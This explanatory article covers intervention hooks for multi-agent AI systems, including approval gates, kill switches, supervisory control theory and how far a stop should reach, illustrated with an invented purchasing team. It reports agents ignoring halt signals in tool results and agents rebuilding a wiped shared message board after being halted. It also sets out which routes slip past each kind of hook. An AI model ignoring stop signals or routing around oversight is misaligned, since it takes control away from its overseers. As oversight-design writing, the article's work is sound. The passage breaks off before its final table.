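# Intervention hooks in multi-agent AI systems: how to pause or redirect agents that work together

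## What is an intervention hook, and what changes when agents work as a team?

An intervention hook is a point built into an AI system where a person or a program can pause, block or redirect what the system is doing. Hooks matter mainly for AI agents, which are language models that choose and carry out actions instead of only writing text. In a 2026 post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, and it repeats this loop until it completes the task or needs an answer from a person.

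Tools are the services through which an agent acts, such as an email account or an ordering system. The runtime is the software around the model that runs the agent, delivers its messages and executes its tool calls. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) review this software, which they call the "harness". They note that in production it usually enforces a maximum number of steps, a cost ceiling and a timeout, because an agent can otherwise loop indefinitely. A step limit is one of the crudest intervention hooks.

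### How teams of agents are arranged

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, share resources or delegate work to one another. Some of these systems are large. The Chinese company Moonshot says its Kimi K2.6 system uses up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps (cited in Zhang, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*).

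In an orchestrated team, a single agent or program, called the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and collects the results. Sub-agents may create further sub-agents, which makes the team a hierarchy. The orchestrator is the obvious place to start when intervening.

A peer-to-peer team has no such place. Its agents hand work directly to one another, and there may be no agent with a full view of the work. Zhou and colleagues describe protocols that support these direct handoffs, including Google's A2A, which lets one agent look up what another offers, hand it a task under a known contract and follow its progress.

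In a market, agents with different owners buy from and sell to each other. This is the least settled of the three arrangements. Zhang's list of six recurring team forms does not include it, and the closest match in Zhou and colleagues' review is a pair of commerce protocols, one for catalogues and checkout and one for payments. Intervention is difficult in a market because a company can halt its own buying agent but not the seller's.

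Real systems mix these forms, and so does this invented purchasing team. A planner receives the shopping list and delegates the price search to a researcher. The researcher sends quotes directly to a buyer, which places a €400 order every two minutes. A bookkeeper records the orders. The supplier accepts cancellations only within ten minutes of an order.

Suppose the researcher starts sending quotes for the wrong product at 10:00, and the buyer acts on the first at once. If the purchasing manager halts the buyer at 10:07, the buyer has placed four wrong orders worth €1,600, and the manager can still cancel all of them. If the halt comes at 10:15, there are eight wrong orders worth €3,200. The manager can no longer cancel the three from 10:00, 10:02 and 10:04, so €1,200 is lost. After that, every two minutes of delay adds another €400 to the loss, while the recoverable amount stays at about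 €2,000.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

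### The six parts of a hook

A complete description of a hook has six parts. The right-hand column fills them in for one possible hook on the buyer.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The moment in the run at which the hook can fire | The buyer calls the ordering tool |
| Trigger | The condition that makes it fire | The price is 20% above the last order for the same item |
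| Controller | The person or program that decides | The purchasing manager |
| Action | What the controller can do | Permit the order, refuse it or change the quantity |
| Scope | The part of the system that the intervention affects | This order only |
| Resumption | How work continues afterwards | The buyer receives the decision and takes the next quote |

Commercial software already has much of this structure. Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the documentation for hooks in the coding agent Claude Code, uses the terms "hook event", "matcher" and "handler" for roughly the first three parts. In its worked example, the agent is about to run a command that deletes a folder and its contents. The event "before a tool call" fires. The matcher checks that the tool is the command line, and a further condition checks that the command is a deletion. If both checks pass, the handler, a short script, reads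 the full command and returns a refusal. Claude Code blocks the call and shows the model the reason, and the model carries on with its task. If the command had deleted only a single file, the script would have returned nothing. That does not count as approval, so the ordinary permission rules would still have applied.

Triggers differ in how much they assume about what trouble looks like. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on steering coding agents, compares several. One earlier system reviews a stretch of the agent's recent work at intervals. Another runs a simple monitor for repetition, stagnation and skipped phases, and requests advice only when it detects one of them. The trigger in *PAUSE* fires at the agent's first edit to the source code, whether or not anything looks wrong. For the buyer, the equivalent would be a check on the first order of each morning. This check needs no detector, but it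 would miss an error that began at 10:00.

The controller can be a program. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate steering agent in which a fast process that uses little compute decides when to intervene, and a slower one works out how. The paper reports improvements for both single agents and teams. Whether the controller is a program or a person, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, rather than the agents themselves, to decide when an action needs human approval.

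A hook can respond without halting any agent. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025), an automated supervisor has access to the whole team's record and can let a repetitive but productive agent continue, add a hint to what the agent reads, rewrite what it reads, or call in another agent to verify a fact.

Resumption is the part that designers can most easily leave out. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) defines an intervention as temporary, with the automated process taking over again after some time or event. On that view, a proper interface must also support ending the intervention and revising its unwanted effects. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) treats an intervention as the interval of steps from *t*<sub>s</sub> to *t*<sub>e</sub> during which a person acts in place of a single web agent. Its handback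 indicator is 1 if *t*<sub>e</sub> is smaller than the total number of steps, meaning the agent acts at least once more, and 0 otherwise. A team would need one such value per agent, since the buyer may resume while the researcher stays halted.

### Gates, pauses, redirections and stops

An approval gate holds an action until someone permits it. A pause halts agents but keeps their state so they can continue later. A redirection changes what agents work on or what they know, with or without a halt. A permanent stop ends the run. In one morning, the purchasing manager might confirm each order by hand, pause the buyer to check a quote, tell the researcher to use only approved suppliers, and finally shut the team down and cancel any orders the supplier still allows them to cancel.

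*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that control physical machines, uses a different classification, with five modes of human authority: approval before every execution, approval only in high-risk situations, interruption at any time, direct takeover, and review afterwards. A takeover is a pause during which a person does the agent's work. Review afterwards becomes an intervention only when somebody acts on it.

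Approval gates are the most common hook in practice. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found them in 15 production systems, 5 academic papers and 4 plugins, and describes them as the only category in its survey that pauses an agent so that a human can decide. These pauses slow the agent down. If the manager takes five minutes over each order and the buyer waits, the buyer can place at most twelve orders an hour instead of thirty. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts, which is why Claude Code can also present a whole plan for approval before it begins.

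Hooks of all these types can either block an action or only watch it. In Claude Code, a hook that fires before a tool call can prevent it, but one that fires after a successful call cannot. A watching hook can still be useful where effects are reversible. If the bookkeeper's record of each order reaches the manager within a minute, there are still nine minutes to cancel the order.

Some hooks sit in between. *AgentTether* (2026), built for single agents, has one that fires after a tool has run but before the agent receives the result. It checks for signs of drift and, if it decides to act, appends a correction to the result. The hook runs too late to prevent the tool's effect, but it can change what the agent reads before its next decision. Such a hook between the price search and the researcher could have caught the wrong quotes before any order existed.

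A message telling an agent to stop is not a blocking hook, because the agent can ignore it. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested six models, each working as a single agent, by placing a halt signal in the results of their tool calls and leaving them to comply. The agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%) and took 195 further actions in total after the signal. One Gemini model stopped in all 20 of its trials, and each of the others stopped in at most 5 of 20. When the runtime scanned each tool result and ended the loop itself, the stop worked in all 120 trials. The design guarantees this result, as the paper acknowledges, so it confirms that the engineering works but is not evidence about the models. It also applies only to agents whose tool calls pass through that runtime.

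### What a team adds

A single agent runs in one loop, and ending that loop prevents further decisions, though a payment already on its way may still arrive. Zhang describes a team's run as a graph of events in which an orchestrator creates sub-agents, agents exchange messages and call tools, results return, and something combines them. An intervention at one of those events can let all the others continue.

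Messages already sent are the simplest case. Suppose the manager pauses the researcher at 10:07, when three of its quotes are waiting for the buyer. The hook works as designed, and the researcher halts at once. But nobody has paused the buyer, so it works through the three quotes at its usual pace and spends another €1,200 on wrong orders by 10:12.

Stopping an agent does not stop the work it has delegated. If the manager stops the planner, the researcher and the buyer still have their instructions and keep spending €200 a minute. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators cannot always see when agents create sub-agents or pass work down long chains, and Anthropic acknowledges that work by parallel subagents no longer appears as a single thread that a user can follow and steer. Designers can extend hooks to delegated work. In Claude Code, hooks from the general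 settings also fire when a subagent calls a tool, so a ban on a dangerous command applies to subagents too. The hook also receives an identifier for the subagent that made the call.

Changing a delegated task is harder than banning a command. Zhang notes that an intervention at the wrong decision is either wasted, because the system reverts, or destructive, because downstream sub-agents continue on stale assumptions. If the manager halves the planner's budget at 10:07 and the buyer never receives the new figure, the planner and the buyer will be working from different budgets. In a curated pool of 84 works up to May 2026, Zhang found no paper that trains agents to make this kind of mid-run steering work.

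Agents may also react when another agent is interrupted. Suppose the manager pauses only the buyer, and order confirmations stop arriving. The planner has instructions to keep the shelves full and cannot tell a paused buyer from a crashed one, so it starts a second buyer with the same list. The manager's pause does not cover the second buyer, so orders resume. When the manager releases the first buyer, the two place duplicate orders at twice the old rate. This scenario is based on reasoning about how such teams are built, not on a measured result. The joint guidance includes a related hypothetical in which a small orchestration flaw causes agents to repeatedly replan and hand off unclear subtasks until the traffic strains the system. A pause that the other agents cannot recognise could plausibly have the same effect.

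Finally, agents can coordinate outside the channels their designers intended. The agencies list hidden channels among the ways one compromised agent can spread bad plans to its peers, but agents can also coordinate this way without an attacker. For example, the researcher and the buyer might share a supplier spreadsheet. If the researcher writes "reorder twelve" in the notes column and the buyer reads it as an instruction, a hook on the messages between them won't fire, because no message was sent. A hook on the ordering tool will still fire, because the order has to pass through that tool.

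## Where in a multi-agent system can a hook be placed?

As the shared spreadsheet shows, a hook's position determines what information it has and which actions it can prevent. The table begins with the plan, before anything has happened, and ends with the machine an agent runs on.

| Layer | What a hook there can read | What it can stop | What passes it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The steps an agent intends to take | A bad plan, before work starts | Steps that agents improvise later |
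| Delegation or creation of an agent | Which agent hands out which task | A new task or a new agent | Requests to agents that are already running |
| Message | Sender, recipient and text | Delivery | Anything agents exchange by another route |
| Shared memory | Reads and writes of common files | A write, or what a reader receives | Changes by programs outside the runtime |
| Tool call | The tool's name and its inputs | An action, before it takes effect | The same action through a different tool |
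| Credential | Which identity requests which service | Further use of that service under that identity | Actions the service has already accepted |
| Network connection | Destination, volume and sometimes content | Contact with other machines | Work inside one machine, and traffic on other routes |
| Host machine | Running programs and their system actions | The agent's program | Copies elsewhere, and requests already sent |

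### Plans and new agents

A plan is easy to correct, but nothing forces the agents to follow it. Even after the purchasing manager approves a faultless plan, the researcher can still send quotes for the wrong product. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) focuses on tool calls instead, because an agent's reasoning has external effects only through the calls it makes.

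A hook on delegation has the narrower job of controlling whether one agent can start another. In Claude Code, an agent starts a subagent by calling a tool named "Agent". Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, a guide for developers who build their own agents on the same software, lists this tool among those a hook can match. A hook that fires before the call could stop the planner in the earlier example from starting a second buyer while the first is paused.

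Claude Code also has an event for the start of a subagent, but a hook on it runs too late to block it. The blog AgentsRoom lists fifteen Claude Code events that can block an action and fifteen that cannot, and it puts the start of a subagent in the second group. Task creation and task completion are in the first. Anthropic's example for task completion is a hook that requires tests to pass before a task closes. In the bookkeeper's case, a hook might keep the morning's task open until the recorded orders match the shopping list. That check would find the wrong orders, though probably after the supplier's ten minutes had run out.

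None of these hooks fires if the planner sends a message asking the researcher, which is already running, to place the orders.

### Messages and shared memory

Microsoft's AutoGen, a framework for building multi-agent systems, lets developers intercept messages. According to *Source code for autogen_core._single_threaded_agent_runtime*, one of its runtimes puts all messages through a single queue. Developers can add "intervention handlers", which receive each message before the runtime sends or publishes it. A handler can return the message to let delivery go ahead, or return a marker that drops it. If a handler returns nothing, the runtime warns the developer that this may be a mistake.

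Microsoft's *User Approval for Tool Execution using Intervention Handler* uses this mechanism to require a user's approval before a tool runs. To run Python code, one agent sends a request to a second agent, which executes the tools. The handler checks each outgoing message for a tool request. If it finds one, it shows the user the tool's name and arguments and asks for a yes or no. Any answer other than "y" raises an error, and the second agent never receives the request. Microsoft's *Termination using Intervention Handler* describes a handler that ends a run when it detects a termination message.

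In the purchasing team, pausing only the researcher leaves the three quotes that were waiting for the buyer at 10:07 in the queue, but a handler of this kind could hold them. However, Microsoft recommends the single-queue runtime for development and standalone applications, and considers it unsuitable for high throughput or many simultaneous tasks. The approval gate also works only when tool requests are sent as messages, so it could not intercept a call that the buyer made to the ordering tool directly from its own code.

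Shared memory needs its own hooks, which can act on the writer or the reader. On the writer's side, a Claude Code hook can match the tools that write and edit files, and refuse the change. The matcher compares only tool names, so this hook does not fire when an agent alters the same file from the command line. Claude Code can also watch a named file, but that hook fires only after the file has changed on disk.

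On the reader's side, a hook that fires after a tool call can replace the tool's output before the model receives it. When the buyer opens the supplier spreadsheet, such a hook could blank the notes column, so the instruction "reorder twelve" would stay in the file but not reach the buyer. The buyer would also lose any legitimate notes.

### Tool calls

The tool call is the last point where the agent's own runtime can prevent an action. Anthropic lets a hook allow the call, refuse it, ask the user, or defer it. Deferring ends the agent's turn so that the call can resume later. The hook can also rewrite the call's inputs. In one example, it changes the path of every file the agent writes so that the file is saved in an isolated folder. For the buyer, a hook could cut the quantity from twelve to two and allow the order.

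Several hooks may check the same call in parallel, and the strictest decision applies. A hook that runs in the background cannot block anything, because the agent has already continued. Other developers use much the same design. Snowflake's *Hooks* describes hooks that can allow, block or modify an operation. In the Strands Agents framework, a hook returns typed actions such as Deny, Guide, Confirm and Transform, according to Classmethod's *I tried out the Interventions feature of Strands Agents*.

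A hook that checks one call at a time misses patterns, such as a series of €400 orders that may each look reasonable but add up to too much. ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, therefore keeps an ordered record of an agent's tool calls, along with running totals and facts such as which source a document came from. *AgentSpec* (2025) lets developers write rules that fire before an action, after a change in the agent's state, or when the agent declares its task finished. With a running total, a hook on the buyer could block the sixth €400 order of the day, which would take spending above €2,000. In a team, the total has to cover every buyer, since two buyers with separate counters could spend €4,000.

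A tool-call hook also has to match every tool that can produce the effect. If the buyer has access to the command line, it may be able to reach the supplier's website without using the ordering tool. The designer must then hook the command line too, or rely on a layer below the runtime.

### Credentials, connections and machines

Controlling credentials can stop an agent whether it uses the ordering tool or a command-line script, because a supplier that requires a login will require it from both. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert recommends giving each agent workload its own identity, limiting what that identity can reach, and revoking its access if necessary. If the whole purchasing team shares one identity, the manager cannot cut off the buyer without also cutting off the bookkeeper.

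Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends credentials that expire on their own. These limit how long a forgotten agent can act, but they are slow to stop one. Suppose the manager wants to stop the buyer at 10:07 but can only decline to renew its credential, which runs until 10:15. The buyer will place four more orders worth €1,600, at 10:08, 10:10, 10:12 and 10:14.

A credential check identifies who is making a request but shows little about what the agent does with its access. A gateway can show more. It is a server that all the agents' calls to tools and outside services pass through, so it can inspect them and refuse some. Sherlock would use one to look for sudden jumps in call rates, unusually large data transfers and repeated refusals. The faulty purchasing team would show none of these signs, because the buyer orders at its normal rate, each order is small, and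 the supplier accepts them all. A gateway is still useful in a market, where a company can refuse traffic from a seller's agent even though it cannot halt that agent.

The host machine is the lowest layer. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, calls the endpoint, the device on which agents run, "the control point for AI agent security". According to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint* (2026), the company argues that this is where an agent reasons, plans and runs code. CrowdStrike sells software for these devices, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument also fits a coding agent on an employee's laptop better than a team of agents running on several companies' servers. Nvidia's Sentry, launched in September 2026, also works at this layer. IT Brew describes it as hardware-level protection for monitoring and quarantining agents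 that leave their boundaries.

### Products that end an agent

On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike introduced an "AI Kill Switch" that combines several of these layers, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. CrowdStrike says that when an authorised administrator triggers the switch, it terminates the running agent, prevents the agent from launching again on the chosen machine or group of machines, cuts off the agent's access to the company network, and records each action in an audit trail.

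CrowdStrike's announcement gives no stopping times or failure rates, and it is unclear about the layer at which the stop takes place. The company promises to end an agent "where it runs", but also says that the stop works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". That wording suggests that the launch version acts on calls passing through the gateway, so a program on the machine might continue its local work.

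TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists several similar products that already existed. Straiker's product can suspend an individual agent or revoke its access to particular tools and data. JetStream Security's product can disable one agent without disrupting the rest. Trust3 AI's product can activate automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set threshold.

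Suppose the purchasing manager uses a switch of this kind on the buyer at 10:07. The buyer stops, and the block on relaunching prevents the planner from starting another buyer on the same machine, but the block does not cover machines outside the chosen group. The four orders already submitted still need to be cancelled. The researcher, which caused the problem, keeps sending wrong quotes to any agent that accepts them.

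Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the cybersecurity company Mitiga, makes a broader objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He compares the kill switch to a brake, because the driver still has to know when to press it. He argues that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time", and proving afterwards what the agent did. The purchasing example supports him, because all the wrong orders carry the buyer's name. The manager will probably suspect the buyer first and lose time before checking the researcher.

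CrowdStrike has a partial answer, because the switch is part of a larger monitoring product, Falcon Guardian. According to Verdict, it keeps an inventory of running and dormant agents, identifies who deployed them, and traces prompts and tool calls to the system actions that followed. This record should make the researcher's part easier to find, if the researcher runs on a device the product monitors. An automatic trigger like Trust3 AI's would save the manager time, but somebody still has to design a score that drops for the right agent.

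A standing rule on the ordering tool blocks a suspicious order without anyone having to work out which agent caused it. But the rule only catches bad orders that someone described in advance.

### Events that a hook can and cannot forbid

In the 1980s, control engineers began studying whether any hook can enforce a given rule. Ramadge and Wonham founded what is now called supervisory control theory and surveyed it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). The theory treats a system as a source of events, such as a machine breaking down or a packet arriving. The basic version considers only the order of events, not their clock times.

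Let *L* be the set of all event sequences, or histories, that can physically occur, and let *K* be the smaller set that the designer permits. Every beginning of a history in either set also belongs to that set. The designer divides the events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can forbid, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. After each event, the supervisor may forbid some of the controllable events that could come next, but it cannot make any event happen. Reniers and Cai (2024) explain in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* that the supervised system chooses among the events that remain allowed.

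Write Σ<sub>u</sub> for the set of uncontrollable events. The permitted behaviour *K* is controllable if

*K*Σ<sub>u</sub> ∩ *L* ⊆ *K*

*K*Σ<sub>u</sub> is the set of all permitted histories followed by one uncontrollable event. Intersecting it with *L* keeps only the sequences that can occur, and the condition requires all of these to be permitted. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) gives the example of a machine that a user can start, operate and stop but cannot prevent from breaking. A specification that the break event violates is therefore not controllable.

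In the purchasing team, three events can occur in order: a wrong quote reaches the buyer (*q*), the buyer submits an order (*o*), and the payment settles (*p*). The possible histories are *L* = {ε, *q*, *qo*, *qop*}, where ε is the empty history. The manager has a hook on the ordering tool, so *o* is controllable. The other two events are uncontrollable because no hook covers the quotes, and the supplier and the bank control settlement.

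Suppose the manager wants to let the order go out but stop it before payment. The permitted behaviour is then {ε, *q*, *qo*}. After *qo*, the uncontrollable event *p* can occur, and *qop* is not in the permitted set. The condition fails, so no hook on the ordering tool can enforce this rule.

Now suppose the manager permits only {ε, *q*}. The only uncontrollable event that can follow ε is *q*, which is permitted. After *q*, there is nothing to settle yet, and the only possible next event is *o*, which the hook can forbid, so the condition holds. If nobody can block the settlement of a submitted order, the hook must be placed before submission. If the bank agreed to add a new hook that held payments until the manager released them, *p* would become controllable and the first rule would be enforceable too.

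The obvious remedy is to cancel the wrong order, since the supplier accepts cancellations for ten minutes. In the original theory, however, a supervisor can permit a cancellation but cannot cause one. Reniers and Cai add forcible events, which a supervisor can trigger and which pre-empt all other events at that moment, including uncontrollable ones. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, give an emergency shutdown as an example. A kill switch forces an event in this way, whereas an approval gate can only forbid one. If a controller can force a cancellation after *qo*, the buyer may submit orders freely, because the wrong ones will be cancelled before they settle. But the model assumes that a forced event takes effect at once, whereas a real cancellation has to reach the supplier within the ten minutes.

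*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) applies the theory to language-model agents. When the model proposes a tool call, the software maps it to a step in a Petri net, a diagram that tracks the state of a process. The net determines whether the step is currently possible, and a supervisor determines whether it is permitted. The designers compute the supervisor in advance so that it stays safe under outcomes nobody can control.

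The paper also points out that in the classical theory of factory control, a forbidden event does not occur, while an agent receives the refusal as an error and may propose the action again. A buyer whose €400 order is refused might try two €200 orders. A hook that treats every submission as the same event will refuse those too, but one that checks only orders above €300 will let them through.

The calculation is difficult for large teams. Ramadge and Wonham note that the basic computations grow only polynomially with the number of states, but that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of component processes. In one of their examples, two users share a resource and each is idle, requesting it or using it, which gives nine joint states. Four purchasing agents with three states each would have 81, and 300 such agents, the number of sub-agents Moonshot gives for its largest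 teams, would have 3<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>143</sup>. Ramadge and Wonham discuss using separate supervisors for parts of a system to reduce the problem. A designer can also model only events such as orders and payments and leave out most of what the agents do.

### Events that a hook cannot observe

The purchasing calculation assumed that the supervisor observes every event. If the supervisor misses some events, different histories can look the same to it, and it must respond to them in the same way. Tong and Cai state the classical result that a supervisor producing exactly the permitted behaviour exists if and only if that behaviour is both controllable and observable.

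The idea of observability is credited to Lin and Wonham. Let *P*(*s*) be what remains of a history *s* after deleting the events the supervisor cannot observe. Observability requires that, for any two permitted histories *s* and *s*′ with *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s*′), if a controllable event *e* is permitted after *s* and can occur after *s*′, then it is also permitted after *s*′. Otherwise the supervisor would have to allow *e* after *s* and block it after *s*′, despite having observed the same events in both cases.

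The shared spreadsheet breaks this condition. Suppose the planner sometimes writes a genuine request for twelve items in the notes column (*a*), and the researcher sometimes writes a mistaken one (*b*). Either note leads the buyer to submit an order for twelve (*o*). The manager wants to permit the order when it follows a genuine request (*ao*) and forbid it when it follows a mistaken one (*bo*). The hook on the ordering tool can block either order, but it has no access to the spreadsheet and receives the same order in both cases, so it must permit both or refuse both.

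A hook that only observes would help the manager here, though more blocking power would not. Claude Code passes a subagent's identifier to its hooks, so a hook that fires after each write to the spreadsheet could record which agent wrote the note. The hook on the ordering tool could then use that record to tell *a* from *b*. If such a record is impossible, the manager can require the planner to send its requests as messages and refuse any order for twelve without such a message.

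Forcing an event does not solve the problem, because a controller that automatically cancelled every order for twelve would also cancel the planner's genuine orders. Tong and Cai proved that when supervisors work only by forcing events and have partial observation, two rules can each be enforceable even though a rule that permits everything either of them permits is not. So there is in general no single least restrictive way to halt the system, and the designer has to choose which legitimate work to give up.

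## How much of the system should one intervention stop?

The same hook on the ordering tool could hold a single order or block every agent in the company from using it. To compare the options, we can add a restocker to the purchasing team. This agent orders cleaning supplies every ten minutes from a fixed price list. It never reads the researcher's quotes, but the bookkeeper records its orders along with the buyer's. As before, the researcher starts sending wrong quotes at 10:00, and at 10:07 three of them are waiting for the buyer.

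| Scope | Intervention at 10:07 | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Refuse the next wrong order | The buyer moves on to the next wrong quote |
| One agent | Pause the researcher | The buyer works through the three waiting quotes |
| One link | Block messages from the researcher to the buyer | The buyer still has the quotes it received earlier |
| An agent and everything it delegated | Pause the researcher and any sub-agents it created | The buyer, because the researcher never delegated anything to it |
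| A group | Pause the researcher, the buyer and the bookkeeper | The planner and the restocker |
| The whole system | Pause every agent | Nothing |

### What each error costs

Stopping too little of the system lets harm continue, and stopping too much interrupts correct work. Pausing only the researcher still costs €1,200 in wrong orders. If the manager instead halts the whole team for an hour, the restocker misses six orders. Assuming each missed order costs the company €30 in extra work, the halt costs €180, which is less than one minute of wrong orders at €200. With these numbers, the manager should stop everything first and release the healthy agents later. In a hospital, where a restocker might order medicines, a needless halt could easily be the worse error.

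Stopping too much of a system does more harm when more people rely on it. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that if an entire model became unavailable, the workflows built on it could break down overnight. He expects economic harm if somebody uses such a switch too readily or without clear standards.

A narrow intervention can also fail because agents find a way around it. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents turned a shared software repository into a message board during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but within two days newly started agents had built another board.

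### Finding every agent that depends on a fault

A directed graph can reduce the guesswork. It has a point for each agent and an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever B uses A's output. In the purchasing team's graph, arrows go from the planner to the researcher and the restocker, from the researcher to the buyer, and from both the buyer and the restocker to the bookkeeper.

The search for the scope starts with the faulty agent and adds every agent that one of its arrows points to. It then follows the arrows from the agents just added, and repeats until a round adds nobody new. If the researcher is faulty, the first round adds the buyer and the second adds the bookkeeper, whose accounts now contain wrong orders. No arrow leaves the bookkeeper, so the search ends, and the planner and the restocker can keep working. The search follows each arrow at most once, so it stays fast in a large team.

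*Recursive Governance* (2026) works through a larger example with 17 agents. When one agent fails, the method blocks the six that depend on it, directly or through other agents, and leaves the remaining ten running. The example is a calculation on an invented system, so it illustrates the method but does not test it.

Adding one arrow can change which agents the search returns. If the bookkeeper sends spending totals to the planner, the search continues from the bookkeeper to the planner and then to the restocker, so it returns the whole team. The agents in such a loop should usually stop together, because if the manager corrects only the researcher, the planner may send the researcher a new task based on the false totals.

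This graph differs from the tree of who delegated to whom. Zhan and colleagues describe permissions as flowing down the tree from parent to child, while data crosses between its branches. So pausing "an agent and everything it delegated" leaves the buyer running.

Time also matters, because an agent that read the researcher's quotes at 9:50 received correct ones. Zhan and colleagues define an item as tainted if it belongs to the original fault or used another item after that item became tainted. Their system therefore builds its graph during the run, from a log of what each agent actually read. Zhang's event graph could supply much of the same information.

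The first visible symptom is often a poor place to start the search. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between where an error began and where it showed. In 85 of the runs, the error had crossed between at least two parts of the system, typically from one agent's beliefs into a message and then into an action. If the bookkeeper is the first to notice a strange order, the manager has to follow the arrows back to the researcher, then forward to everyone affected.

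### When the graph is wrong

An arrow from one agent to another shows that an error could have spread, but the receiving agent may have caught it. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents that pass on an upstream error from agents that correct it, and adds that an agent can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In *MAS-Gate*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate how much one agent took from another by having a language model judge whether the upstream output implies the downstream one. A low score might justify leaving the downstream agent running, but agreement between two outputs does not prove that either caused the other.

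A method from databases can help when a graph covers too much. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points to an algorithm called Delete and Rederive. When a fact changes, the algorithm deletes every record that might depend on it, then restores those that still have other support. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) applies a similar check to agents with a stored memory, sparing items with independent, trusted support. In the purchasing team, the manager could hold every order since 10:00 and release those whose price matches the one on the supplier's own website.

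Tracing everything downstream of a fault is still valuable when ordinary checks miss it. In a scientific workflow in *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026), two labels in the source table are swapped, but all seven steps pass their mandatory checks. When a correction arrives, the system flags the table and the six results built from it, then recomputes all six, which changes the recommended setting.

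In the most direct test, missing arrows in a dependency graph did more damage than surplus ones. Retinraj (2026), in *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, gave a single agent planning tasks in procurement, scheduling and resource allocation, then changed the facts four times. After each change, the agent reviewed the decisions that the graph's arrows linked to the changed facts. A plan counted as correct only if every decision in it was right.

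On a subset of 30 tasks, 88.3% of the smaller model's plans and 70.8% of the larger model's were correct when they used the graph. Both rates fell to 0% when Retinraj deleted about 30% of the graph's links, and to 9.2% when he limited the review to decisions that directly used the changed fact. Adding surplus links left accuracy about the same but raised the number of decisions under review from 5.9 to 9.5 with the smaller model.

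Links were missing because an agent that had chosen supplier A without reading about B and C produced a graph that contained only A. When A became unsuitable, the graph offered no replacement. Adding a directory of the available records solved this for the larger model on new tasks, where it matched the 100% accuracy of a complete review. With the smaller model, accuracy was 84.8%, against 99.6% for a complete review. These tests cover one agent's decisions under explicit rules, so the percentages may not carry over to teams, but the asymmetry probably does, since a search cannot follow a link that was never recorded.

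### How errors spread through teams of language models

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in teams of agents built on six common frameworks. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams with a designated reviewer.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a central agent coordinates the workers, an error planted in the central agent spread to 100% of the team. An error planted in a worker spread to 15.9% of the team in one framework and 9.7% in the other. A worker's error could reach every other agent through the central agent, but the central agent usually did not pass it on. A fault in the central agent therefore justifies stopping much of the system immediately, while a fault in a worker may allow time to check the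 central agent first.

Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for an error to grow in its early stages:

βρ(*A*) > δ

Here β is the chance that one agent's error passes to an agent that reads it, and δ is the rate at which agents recover. *A* is the table of who reads whom, and its spectral radius, ρ(*A*), measures how strongly the connections reinforce each other. The condition can miss errors that spread through a team without loops, because ρ(*A*) is zero in any such team. It predicts no growth in the original purchasing team, although the researcher's error still reaches the buyer and the bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper reports to the planner, the four agents form a loop and ρ(*A*) becomes 1. An error can then keep circulating if β is greater than δ. Xie and colleagues call the measure a heuristic.

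One containment system breaks each message into claims and compares them with claims already confirmed. If it finds a contradiction, it returns the message to its sender. Across tests with planted false claims, the setting that used the least text processing kept the false claim out of 89% of final results, and 88% of runs produced a result that was both usable and free of it. The strictest setting raised these figures to 94% and 93%, but used 2.7 times as much text processing for each usable result.

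Two rival methods intervene at a coarser scope. One checks whole messages, and the other checks which agent may act next. They kept the error out of 79% and 76% of final results respectively, but mostly by stopping the work, and only 11% and 16% of runs ended with something usable. Detecting the error without blocking it barely helped. When Xie and colleagues removed the blocking step from their own system, 3.1% of results escaped the error, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

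### Comparing scopes directly

Zhan and colleagues tested the same faults with interventions of different scopes. Their teams of seven agents worked across three sites, and each run included an alert that correctly identified the faulty output. The table gives the number of runs with no faulty outside action after the alert, and the median share of healthy work that survived without being redone.

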